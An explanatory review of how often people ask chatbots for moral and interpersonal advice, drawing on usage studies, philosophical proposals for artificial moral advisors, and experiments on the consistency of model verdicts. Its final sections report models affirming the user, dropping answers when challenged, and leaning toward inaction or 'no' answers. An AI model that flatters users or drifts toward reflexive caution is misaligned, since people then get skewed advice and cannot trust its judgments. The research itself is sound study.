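# Chatbots as everyday moral advisors: how often people ask them and how the answers change users' judgments

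## Moral advice from machines: the background

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Companies offer them for general use, including writing, coding and looking things up, but people also ask them moral questions. A user describes a situation, and the assistant gives moral advice, meaning an answer that states or implies what someone should do or who is in the right.

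Suppose a woman skipped her sister's wedding because their father, whom she no longer speaks to, would be there. She asks an assistant whether she was wrong. It might reply that she was entitled to protect herself, that her sister is probably hurt all the same, and that a phone call would do more good than a text message. This practical advice contains several moral judgments. Saying she was "entitled" to protect herself puts her wellbeing ahead of a family obligation. The assistant gives the sister's hurt some weight, but not enough to make the absence wrong. By recommending a call, it assumes that she should try to repair the relationship. It also relies on her account of what happened, which her sister might dispute. An assistant that declined to take sides and told her that both women's feelings were valid would still be making a moral judgment, because it would be treating the question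 as one without a right answer.

Chatbots can give moral advice even when nobody asks a moral question. *Values in the wild*, a study of real conversations from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, opens with requests that sound purely practical. A parent wants tips on looking after a new baby, and the answer will lean towards caution or convenience. A worker wants help with a difficult boss, which can mean standing up for oneself or keeping the peace. Someone wants help with an apology email, which can admit the mistake or protect the sender's reputation.

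These requests are very different from the puzzles that philosophers and psychologists usually call moral dilemmas, though some of the best-known experiments on machine advice use those puzzles. Moral questions can be divided into three sorts. An abstract dilemma describes invented people in an invented emergency and asks which of two acts is right. An interpersonal conflict involves real people with a shared history, and usually only one of them is writing to the chatbot. With a practical decision that has a moral side, such as which eggs to buy or how to word an apology, the user asks for information or help without mentioning the moral side.

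On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe something they did in a conflict with someone else, and strangers judge whether they were wrong. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) sorted 369,161 of the forum's posts into 29 types, with some posts falling under several. In 44 percent of the posts, someone had done, or wanted to do, something that the other person in a relationship disapproved of. In 24 percent, someone had failed to do what the other person expected, such as attend a wedding. Yudkin and colleagues describe these dilemmas as commonplace, mild, social and mostly about the asker's own conduct. Reddit's users are young, but a follow-up survey of 510 people, representative of the US population, found similar dilemmas.

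Everyday dilemmas also tend to be less clearly structured than textbook cases. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisors, had two language models check 200 dilemmas for a direct clash, in which the two sides stand at opposite ends of one value scale. GPT-5.5 found such a clash in 57 of them and the other model in 49. An experiment limited to direct clashes would therefore exclude roughly three quarters of the dilemmas.

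### The switch and the bridge

The best-known abstract dilemma, the trolley problem, began as one of many examples in an essay on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, by the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967). Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track where five men are working onto a track where one man is working. She compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot assumed that people would not hesitate to let the driver steer but that most would be appalled at the judge, and she wanted to know why, since both trade one life for five.

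One explanation, the doctrine of double effect, holds that it is sometimes permissible to knowingly cause a death that it would be wrong to intend. Foot came to prefer a different explanation, that the driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would be injuring someone to aid others, and the duty to aid is generally weaker than the duty not to harm.

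In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) challenged this account by replacing the driver with a passer-by at a switch. If he does nothing, he kills nobody but fails to save five people. If he throws the switch, he kills one person to save five, as the judge would, yet Thomson thought it permissible for him to do so. She contrasted this with a case on a footbridge, and both cases are now standard in moral psychology. In the switch dilemma, a person can divert a runaway trolley heading for five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the bridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which kills him and stops the trolley.

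A utilitarian judges acts by their total consequences. One death is better than five, so she both throws the switch and pushes the man. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the push as an example of how consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, permits too much.) A deontologist judges acts by duties and prohibitions. Pushing a man to his death breaks an obvious one, and it also uses him as a means to save the others. Thomson considers a test, in the spirit of Kant, for whether an act uses someone: would the five still survive if the one person vanished just before the act? At the switch they would, but on the bridge nothing would be left to stop the trolley.

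Deontologists can disagree about the switch. Someone who takes the ban on killing strictly will not throw it. Thomson, who writes that "rights trump utilities", would still let the bystander throw it, because he only redirects an existing threat, and turning a trolley, unlike shoving a man, does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. She found the vanishing test too simple. If the side track loops back so that the one man's body stops the trolley, the bystander needs him there, but she thought the bystander may still turn the trolley.

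Popular opinion also favours the switch over the push. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 people for *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. Averaged across countries, 81 percent endorsed the sacrifice at the switch and 51 percent on the bridge, and the switch had more support in every country. The 51 percent is surprisingly high given Thomson's report that everybody she had asked ruled out the push. The sample may explain part of the gap, since it consisted of volunteers on a viral website, about a third of them young, college-educated men. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of the push has risen over recent decades.

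Experimenters like the pair because they can keep the count at five against one while changing anything else. Any shift in people's answers then points to the detail the researchers changed, as *Small-scale utilitarianism* explains. The cases also provoke a real conflict of intuitions, which *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* gives as another reason for their popularity. Answers are also easy to score. In *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents’ Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, a "yes" to either act counts as utilitarian and a "no" as deontological. These labels describe only the answers, not the reasoning behind them, so Thomson would be scored as a utilitarian for turning the switch.

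Sacrificial dilemmas are also useful for research on advice. Researchers can show one group an argument for the sacrifice and another group an argument against it, then measure the advice's effect by comparing the two groups' answers. Everyday dilemmas, such as whether to miss a sister's wedding, are harder to study this way because the circumstances differ for each person who asks.

### Where an assistant's answer comes from

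An assistant's verdict on the wedding comes from its training, not from a rule about weddings. The developer first trains a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. That text includes advice columns, novels, sermons and forum disputes, so a model that predicts it well has also learned how people argue about family obligations. At this stage, the model will continue a question in any plausible way, including with more questions.

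Further training turns a language model into a chatbot that answers requests. In one common method, people compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the preferred ones more likely. Raters who prefer warm answers to blunt ones therefore shape the chatbot's moral advice, even if none of the requests they saw involved a moral question.

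Developers also train models to follow written principles. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how the company applied one such document, which it calls Claude's constitution, to relationship advice. Staff created artificial scenarios in which, for instance, a user criticises Claude's first assessment or supplies a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution. This training gives the developer influence over the answers but not full control. In *Values in the wild*, Anthropic concedes that it cannot be certain the model will keep to the company's preferred values, and that the reason for a given answer is often unclear.

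Chance also affects the answer. At each step, the trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reply about the wedding opens with "No" 60 percent of the time and "Yes" 40 percent. If ten women type the same words, on average six will be cleared of blame and four will be blamed. Each will also get reasons that match her answer, because every later token continues from the earlier ones.

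Developers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, T, which raises the odds between any two candidates to the power 1/T. At T = 1, the odds in this example are 1.5 to 1. At T = 0.5, they become 2.25 to 1, or about 69 percent against 31, and close to zero the more likely opening nearly always wins. Many current assistants write out some reasoning before they reply, so the random selection starts earlier but still occurs. The user's wording also affects the answer, since it is part of the text that the model continues.

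Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that its moral advice varied (*The moral authority of ChatGPT*, 2023). They asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It first argued for the sacrifice, but as they kept asking in different words, it sometimes argued for it and sometimes against it. Because the wording changed, the transcripts don't show how much of the variation came from phrasing and how much from chance.

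### The advisors that philosophers planned

Philosophers had been designing moral advisors for some years by then, and consistency was one of the main intended benefits. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, begin with small failures to act on one's values. Someone who cares about the environment throws a cup into the wrong bin because she does not know what it is made of, and someone who cares about animals buys the wrong eggs because of the picture on the carton. Their "artificial moral advisor" would take the user's own principles, gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that fits them best. An app that finds restaurants with vegan or humanely raised food already did a small part of this.

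The model for the artificial advisor was Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts, can hold them in mind at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer delivers moral judgments that do not depend on anyone's point of view, whereas the artificial advisor's advice would always be implicitly conditional on the user's principles. Experts would build in some basic filters, for example against advice to kill or steal, and within those limits users could choose a version that fits their own principles, such as a Catholic or utilitarian one. Given the same principles and facts, the advisor would always give the same advice.

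Sometimes that advice would look absurd to the person who asked for it. Giubilini and Savulescu count this as a strength. A user who asks for utilitarian guidance and is told to give away half her income may decide to give a third instead, or conclude that she is not a utilitarian. Either way, she has tested her principles against her judgments about cases, a process philosophers call seeking reflective equilibrium.

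Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, doubted that many users would get that far. After choosing their values, users only accept or reject the machine's answers. They need not understand how their values led to those answers, and if the machine broke, they might decide no better than before. People are already reluctant to revise their values, and probably more so when a machine they think reliable keeps basing its answers on them.

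Their alternative was a Socratic assistant. The user proposes a solution first and makes the final decision. Before she decides, the machine asks whether her factual claims hold up, what she means by her terms, and whether her argument follows. It might also warn her that she is short of sleep. Such a system would not give the woman who missed the wedding a verdict, but it might ask what she had promised her sister and whether she would forgive the same absence from her own wedding. Lara (2021) went further in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, arguing that AI could do more than human teaching to improve people morally only if it strengthened their ability to decide for themselves.

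According to Nautilus, some companies approached Lara about the Socratic assistant, but nobody had developed it commercially by the time ChatGPT made the general idea familiar. People instead took their questions to the products they already had. In spring 2026, Anthropic classed about 6 percent of sampled Claude conversations as personal guidance, in which people ask what they should do in their own lives. A general-purpose assistant does not begin by asking for the user's principles. The values in its replies come largely from training that the user never saw, and its answers may change from one day to the next. It will give a verdict on request, but users can also ask it for Socratic questioning.

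The dispute over whether anyone should make artificial moral agents at all is older than these designs. Artificial moral agents are machines that make or act on moral judgments, though definitions differ in how much they require. Lara and Deckers cite Searle for the view that only human beings can make moral decisions, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins for the worry that people who leave moral reasoning to machines give up the practice that develops moral understanding. Asking whether to build such machines assumes that the choice is still open, but assistants became moral advisors without anyone having decided that they should. This raises a second question, which is whether the fact that people already use them this way affects the answer to the first.

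## How often people bring moral and interpersonal questions to chatbots

None of the large studies of chatbot use gives a figure for moral advice, but they do cover related categories, such as requests for personal guidance, emotional conversations and messages about relationships. Relationship guidance makes up about 0.7 percent of a large sample of Claude conversations. In a study of ChatGPT, relationships and personal reflection make up 1.9 percent of messages. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, so 1.9 percent would be about 340 million messages a week.

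In most of these studies, a company draws a random sample from its own records, and a language model sorts each message or conversation into categories that researchers have defined in writing. The researchers see only the totals, which protects users' privacy but makes sorting mistakes hard to spot. The accuracy of the figures also depends on how well the categories are defined.

### Personal guidance on Claude

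Anthropic took a random sample of 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and had roughly 639,000 left after filtering for unique users. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 37,657 of these, or 5.9 percent, as seeking personal guidance. In these conversations, people asked about their own lives, typically with questions like "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?". Anthropic excluded requests for objective information and for opinions in general terms.

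This definition does not fit moral advice very well. If the woman who missed her sister's wedding asks whether she should call her sister, she is clearly seeking personal guidance. If she asks whether she was wrong to stay away, it is less clear, because she wants a judgment on something she has already done. If she asks whether adult children owe their parents any contact at all, her question probably falls outside the definition, although it is the most plainly moral of the three. The definition also covers many decisions with little moral content, such as whether to accept a job offer.

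Health and wellness accounted for 27 percent of the guidance conversations, careers for 26 percent, relationships for 12 percent and personal finance for 11 percent. Since guidance conversations made up 5.9 percent of the sample, about 0.7 percent of all sampled conversations, or some 4,500, sought guidance about a relationship. The true number of interpersonal questions must be higher, because Anthropic filed each conversation only under its most prominent topic. It could have filed a quarrel with a manager under careers, for example, or a family dispute over a parent's treatment under health.

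Anthropic's post also lists ethics as one of nine domains but gives no share for it. Press accounts don't give one either. ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026) and Dogra's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* (2026) both list nine domains, with "consumer" in place of "ethics". Perhaps Anthropic renamed or merged a category. If finance, at 11 percent, is the fourth-largest domain, ethics had a smaller share, equal to less than about 0.65 percent of all sampled conversations. Even an exact figure would miss some moral questions, because it would cover only conversations in which ethics was the main topic. The conversation about the wedding, for example, would count under relationships.

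In 22 percent of cases in the same data, people mentioned other sources of support, including family, friends, professionals and digital sources. This is best read as a minimum for how often people consult other sources, since they have little reason to list for a chatbot every friend they have already asked. Some people told Claude they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. Anthropic acknowledges that the transcripts cannot show whom people would have asked without Claude.

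### An earlier count of emotional conversations

A year earlier, Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reported a figure half as large. It classed 2.9 percent of conversations as "affective", meaning personal exchanges with Claude motivated by an emotional or psychological need. The category covered interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual roleplay. Most of these conversations were interpersonal advice and coaching, while companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 percent of all conversations.

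The two figures cover different sets of conversations, so they don't show that guidance doubled in a year. Decisions about health, careers and money make up almost two thirds of the 2026 category, and many of them involve no emotional exchange of the kind the 2025 study covered. The 2025 study also included people who wanted company and had no decision to make. In 2026, Anthropic also filtered for unique users, which gives heavy users less weight. Relationship conversations are the natural overlap, but the 2025 post doesn't report their share separately.

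Anthropic's appendix to the 2025 study shows how much the selection of conversations depended on small choices of wording. The sample contained 4,459,238 conversations from Free and Pro accounts between 6 and 18 April 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku first removed those whose main purpose was to produce content, such as blog posts and cover letters. Its instructions did not count help with a personal letter to a friend as content creation, so such conversations stayed in. In the next step, however, the instructions placed "composing comforting messages for others" under "other", outside the affective categories. A request for help writing to a sister might therefore pass the first filter and fail the second, depending on how the user described the letter.

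To test the sorting, three people labelled 100 conversations from users who had agreed to share them. They agreed with the model's choice of category 84.3 percent of the time. That rate would be respectable for a common category but is harder to interpret for a rare one. About 97 percent of the sampled conversations were not affective. If the model wrongly tagged one in a hundred of those as affective, these mistakes would account for a third of the 2.9 percent. The overall agreement rate doesn't show how often this happened, and any affective conversations the model missed would make the figure too low. So 2.9 percent is a reasonable estimate of the order of magnitude, but probably not a precise figure.

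To check for emotional conversations that its categories had missed, Anthropic had Claude judge whether each conversation in a separate sample of 116,015 was emotionally significant to the user. The affective categories covered 86 percent of the conversations Claude judged significant. The rest often involved medical information, dream interpretation or poetry analysis, which Anthropic had meant to exclude. Someone who asks what a medical test result means may be frightened, and may go on to ask whom they should tell, but the classifier would treat the question as a request for information.

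### Relationships and practical guidance on ChatGPT

The main study of ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT*, which Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues published as a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research in September 2025. Most of them worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the sample size as 1.5 million conversations, while the article *What ChatGPT Users Want* gives it as 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. Sherwood News' *Here’s how people are actually using ChatGPT* reports that the sample covered May 2024 to June 2025 and included only logged-in adults who had not opted out of sharing their messages for training. The sample is large enough by either count that chance hardly matters, and the definitions are again the main source of doubt.

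A language model assigned each ChatGPT message one of 24 topics, which the researchers combined into seven groups. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that "relationships and personal reflection", the topic closest to interpersonal advice, accounted for 1.9 percent of messages, and games and role-play for another 0.4 percent. This surprised some readers because a Harvard Business Review article had named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. That ranking drew on posts in online forums, where people are more likely to write about a chatbot's help with their marriage than its help with a spreadsheet.

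The largest group was "practical guidance", at 28.3 percent. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* says this group includes how-to advice. "How do I apologise to my sister?" could plausibly count as either how-to advice or a message about a relationship. If the woman then asks ChatGPT to shorten the apology, that message might count as writing. The study labelled individual messages rather than whole conversations, so messages from one conversation about the wedding could fall into three different groups.

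OpenAI also sorts messages by what the user wants. "Asking" messages seek information or advice to help the user make better decisions, including in personal life (OpenAI, 2026). "Doing" messages request a task, and "expressing" messages do neither. In the 2025 study, 49 percent of messages were asking, 40 percent doing and 11 percent expressing. A request for moral advice belongs under asking, even if it is emotional. The 11 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often people seek advice about their feelings or relationships, and may well exclude most of those requests.

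### Messages, conversations and people

The figure for ChatGPT is nearly three times the 0.7 percent for Claude, but the ChatGPT figure is a share of messages, while Claude's is a share of conversations. Long conversations count for more in a share of messages, and conversations about relationships tend to be long. On Claude they averaged 22 turns, compared with fewer than seven for conversations about parenting, according to ThePrint. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which analysed a public collection of chats, also found that conversations about relationships and personal reflection tend to run longer than those about translation or image creation.

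A topic whose conversations are longer than average makes up a larger share of messages than of conversations. If the average Claude conversation lasted eight turns (a number invented for this example), relationship guidance would account for 0.7 × 22 / 8, or about 1.9 percent of all turns, the same as on ChatGPT. This match is weak evidence because the products, users and definitions differ, but the two studies could be describing very similar behaviour.

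Surveys count people rather than conversations, which makes a large difference to the results. A pollster who asks "Have you ever asked a chatbot for advice about a relationship?" counts someone who did so once, two years ago, the same as someone who does it every night. The chance that a person has done it at least once also grows with every conversation. If each conversation independently has the same probability p of being about a relationship, the chance of at least one in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

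Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) provide realistic values of n in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which shares its main title with the OpenAI study. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. The median participant had 60 conversations. A quarter had 15 or fewer, and a quarter had 193 or more. Combining these counts with the shares from Claude gives the following chances.

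| Conversations in a person's history | At least one seeking relationship guidance (0.7% each) | At least one seeking any personal guidance (5.9% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10% | 60% |
| 60 | 34% | 97% |
| 193 | 74% | over 99% |

An accurate poll could find that a third of users have asked a chatbot about a relationship even if such guidance appears in fewer than one in a hundred logged conversations.

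The table almost certainly overstates how many people ask, because it assumes that everyone is equally likely to do so. In practice, some people ask often and others never do. In the most extreme case, 0.7 percent of users would talk only about relationships and the rest would never mention them. The logs would look the same, but only 0.7 percent of users would ever have asked. The median user's chance of ever having asked could therefore be anywhere from under 1 percent to about a third, given the same overall share. Only data that follow individuals can narrow that range.

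*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), another study of donated chat histories, reports the percentage of participants who treated ChatGPT as an adviser, an assistant or a companion in at least one turn, and the number of turns per user for each role. These two measures distinguish how many people have ever used ChatGPT in a role from how much they do so. Participants mostly treated it as an adviser or an assistant. The study counts health and finance as advice, so it doesn't isolate moral questions either.

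Surveys have a different weakness, because respondents supply their own definitions. If two people asked a chatbot how to word a difficult text message, one might say she sought relationship advice and the other that she got help with her writing. But surveys can reach people whom the companies leave out of their samples, including teenagers and users who have opted out of training. They can also cover several products at once, while each company study covers only ChatGPT or only Claude. In the company studies, someone who takes the same problem to both looks like two unrelated users.

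### From shares to volumes

Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the OpenAI study, reports that in mid-2025 over 700 million weekly users sent more than 18 billion messages a week. About 340 million of those messages, or 1.9 percent, concerned relationships and personal reflection, an average of about one message per user every two weeks.

People send many of these messages within the same conversation. If relationship conversations on ChatGPT were as long as those on Claude, at 22 turns, and every turn was a message from the user, 340 million messages would make about 16 million conversations a week. If the turns included the assistant's replies, each conversation would have 11 user messages, and the total would be about 31 million. Both figures are rough because they combine conversation length from one product with message volume from another. Not all of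 these conversations contained a moral question, since personal reflection can be about loneliness or ambition as well as what someone owes a sister.

The total is also out of date. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people who had joined since October 2025 were sending 50 percent more messages a day after six months than when they signed up. The number of weekly users has also grown sharply on every continent since July 2023. If relationships still account for the same share of messages, the weekly number is now well above 340 million.

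### Moral questions under other headings

The calculation leaves out moral questions that the classifier put under other headings, and these could easily outnumber the ones it includes. Practical guidance makes up 28.3 percent of messages, or about 5.1 billion a week. If one in twenty of those raised a moral question (an invented proportion), that would add about 250 million messages a week. Writing requests, such as the apology email in Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, can also raise moral questions that the calculation misses.

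Using OpenAI's categories, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella put 28.8 percent of their 202,590 donated conversations under practical guidance, almost the same share as in OpenAI's data. They point out that this label does not distinguish a question about symptoms from one about religious practice or a personal relationship, so they also derived topics from the conversations themselves. Software turned each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped similar conversations into 500 small clusters per country, and merged these into about 50 topics.

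The results differed by country in ways that the standard categories had hidden. Religious questions were a prominent topic in Nigeria and Pakistan but were not among the 15 largest topics in India or Brazil. Self-reflection and emotional conversations made up 5.5 percent of the total in Brazil and did not reach the top 15 anywhere else. Questions about religious practice are often about what one may or must do, so a count of relationship messages misses a good deal of moral advice in places where people frame it in religious terms. The participants were online gig workers, many of them students, and don't represent their countries, but the finding that the standard categories hid these differences doesn't depend on a representative sample.

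One of the two researchers also read 400 conversations that the classifier had marked as mainly "expressing", 100 from each country. Hardly any only expressed emotion, and nearly all included a request about the personal story being told. Someone in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable there. A student in Pakistan asked during exams whether working only near deadlines was "practically good or bad". A person in Nigeria had paid a large sum to an online seller who then went silent, and asked what to do. Only the user in India is clearly asking for something like a moral verdict, and the student may just want study advice. A reader can make that judgment case by case, but it is difficult to write as a rule for a classifier.

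Anthropic's experience suggests that having a model read every conversation and state what moral question it raises would produce a count that is far too high. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups wrote their own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group. In an appendix to the pilot (2026), Anthropic warns that a model will give an answer even when the conversation offers no basis for one. For example, in a study of attitudes to running, Claude might conclude that a user dislikes running because she asked for book recommendations. A model asked to state the moral question in each conversation would presumably find one even where there is none.

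Anthropic recommends giving the model an explicit way to answer that there is nothing to report. A badly worded prompt can still produce misleading categories. Anthropic strongly suspected this had happened with one question from a group at Oxford, so it withheld all the results for that question. Some questions also worked well on a public collection of chats but failed on Claude's own traffic, which contains less casual and creative use.

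In the pilot, a group at Stanford found that people delegated consequential tasks, defined as work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the Claude conversations it studied. Work that affects others usually has a moral side, even if no one mentions it. Calling help with such work moral advice would be a stretch, but the gap between 0.7 percent and more than half shows how much estimates depend on how explicit a moral question must be to count.

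### Whether the share is growing

OpenAI now publishes usage data regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers July 2024 to September 2026, and its *Data Dictionary* gives the sample as 100,000 messages a month. A topic with a 1.9 percent share would rest on about 1,900 messages, enough to estimate its share to within 0.1 percentage points, before accounting for the random noise that OpenAI adds for privacy. However, the page presents high-level topics such as writing and technical help, so a rise in questions about relationships could be hidden within a broader group.

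Other evidence suggests that personal conversation with chatbots is growing generally. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* found self-expression much more visible in 2025, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that participants increasingly treated the chatbot as a social partner, although they still used it mainly for guidance and practical tasks. The most useful data come from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who compared the first three active months of 449 users with their last three, a median of 20 months apart. The share of conversations marked as expressing rose by 13.7 percentage points on average, and it rose for 81 percent of the users. Because the study followed the same people over time, new users with different habits cannot explain the increase.

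The true share of expressing conversations is much less certain than the trend. By the end of the period, the classifier marked roughly a fifth of conversations as expressing. When one of the researchers checked 194 conversations, only 35 percent of those marked as expressing belonged in that category, and the classifier had found 78 percent of those that did belong. Correcting a 20 percent share for both errors gives 20 × 0.35 / 0.78, or about 9 percent. Most of the wrongly marked conversations were requests for information or help in which the user had also disclosed something personal. These are still relevant to moral advice, because a person who wants a judgment on a quarrel has to describe it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cannot say why such disclosure increased. Users may have learned that more detail gets them better answers, or newer models may have prompted them to disclose more.

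## What the advice is like: consistency, leanings and rated quality

An assistant is consistent if it gives the same verdict on the same moral question regardless of the wording, random variation in sampling or the user's insistence. This matters because a person who describes a quarrel to an assistant presumably wants the answer to depend on what happened. *SaGE* (2024), an early method for measuring consistency in language models, separates it from accuracy and requires no list of correct answers. That suits moral questions, since people rarely agree on the correct answers.

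### Four kinds of consistency

The woman who missed her sister's wedding could check an assistant's verdict in four ways. She could send the same words in a new conversation, where any change in the verdict would come from the random choice of tokens. She could describe the same events in different words to learn whether the phrasing matters. She could object in the same conversation to see whether the assistant changes its verdict. Or she could ask another company's assistant.

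Each kind of consistency can be measured as the share of paired trials that end in the same verdict. In a hypothetical test, a researcher gives an assistant 100 dilemmas twice in identical words and gets the same verdict on 90, so consistency across repeated samples is 90 percent. She then rewords each dilemma, and 75 of the new verdicts match the originals. About 10 of the 25 changes would probably have happened without the rewording, so the wording accounts for roughly 15. A test of objections needs a similar control, such as a neutral reply from the user. The objection also must not add new facts, because a good advisor should respond to those.

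A researcher comparing two assistants also has to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each assistant clears the user of blame in 80 percent of cases without regard to the facts. They will still agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of cases. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). If the two assistants agreed in 84 percent of cases, kappa would be 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

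### Verdicts on everyday disputes

*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude Haiku, on 10,826 posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole?". The models chose from the forum's five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other person is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information to tell. Most models judged every post three times. Each model's verdicts were fairly consistent across these repeats, but agreement between models was poor.

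In one Reddit post, the poster's 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, asked for help buying emergency contraception, and the poster told her to go into the shop and get it herself. Of the seven models, two blamed the poster, two sided with the poster, two blamed nobody and one blamed both. The top comment on Reddit blamed the poster. Across all the posts, the models' combined verdicts came close to the consensus of Reddit users, but someone who consults a single assistant gets only that model's verdict.

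In a second study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) altered 2,939 newer posts. Some edits were trivial, such as adding a remark about the weather. Others changed the point of view, by retelling the story in the third person or removing the forum's jargon from a first-person account. In a separate test, they sent each post without any instructions and had another model sort the free-form replies into the verdicts. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same.

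| Model | Three identical runs | Trivial edits | Changed point of view | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 93% | 83% | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 93% | 77% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87% | 92% | 73% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90% | 92% | 70% | 31% |

DeepSeek looks steadier under trivial edits than under no edits because the first column counts only cases where all three runs matched. Trivial edits therefore added little or nothing to the usual random variation. Changing the point of view had a considerably larger effect, although it added no facts about the dispute. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that such a rewrite can subtly change how close the narrator seems to events, and a careful human judge might respond to that too.

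The last column comes closest to ordinary use, because people who ask for advice don't usually supply a list of verdicts to choose from. It probably exaggerates the instability, because the sample held equal numbers of each main verdict, and so more unstable cases than the forum does, and because two human readers who sorted 100 of the free-form replies agreed on only 66 percent. But the replies also changed in a clear direction. With the standard instructions, the models blamed the poster alone in 38 percent of cases. Without instructions, they did so in 9 percent and gave no verdict in 21 percent. This fits a wider tendency to affirm the person who asks.

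*Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) found similar reticence in four models' answers to 690 invented questions about minor conflicts, each with a request for a judgment such as "Was I wrong?". No model refused to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 Mini and two Llama models more often offered perspectives and suggestions without one. Many users who ask who was right will therefore get only an implied answer.

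Small edits to a story could also change the verdict. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink Earl Grey, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but three blamed him after van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Across all the posts, such self-defence slightly increased blame. Adding that friends thought the narrator had overreacted increased it more, by about four percentage points. The friends' opinion is arguably evidence, so changing the verdict in response isn't clearly a failure.

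The four models agreed with one another on 71 percent of verdicts on average, with pairwise kappas from 0.32 to 0.62. Even models that write out long reasoning before answering changed 19 percent of their verdicts when the researchers varied the instructions.

These experiments don't show what happens when the user objects, because each model received one message and gave one answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite other benchmarks in which models abandon their answers when challenged. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a longer exchange in which two models discuss a Reddit post and must decide together whether the poster was at fault. But the second model has nothing at stake, unlike a woman who has just read that she was wrong to miss a wedding. Anthropic has trained Claude on invented examples of such objections, so it evidently considers them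 important.

### Leanings toward inaction and toward "no"

Some of the inconsistency is systematic. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. When the greater good conflicted with a moral rule, as with whistleblowing or assisted suicide, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more than people did. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias. The models were also more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good.

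The four models' altruism may partly reflect a preference for inaction. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, they chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required a change of course, but 99 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a disliked job that helps many people.

In two further studies, one of which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models leaned toward answering "no". A model with this bias might tell someone that she should not leave an important call to help her roommate if she asks whether to leave, and that she should not stay on it if she asks whether to stay. 404 Media reports that rewording the question this way changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by between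 9.8 and 33.7 points.

The biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned for chat had both biases, while the version with no further training and one tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither. This evidence comes from a single family of models, but the explanation makes sense if raters tend to prefer cautious answers.

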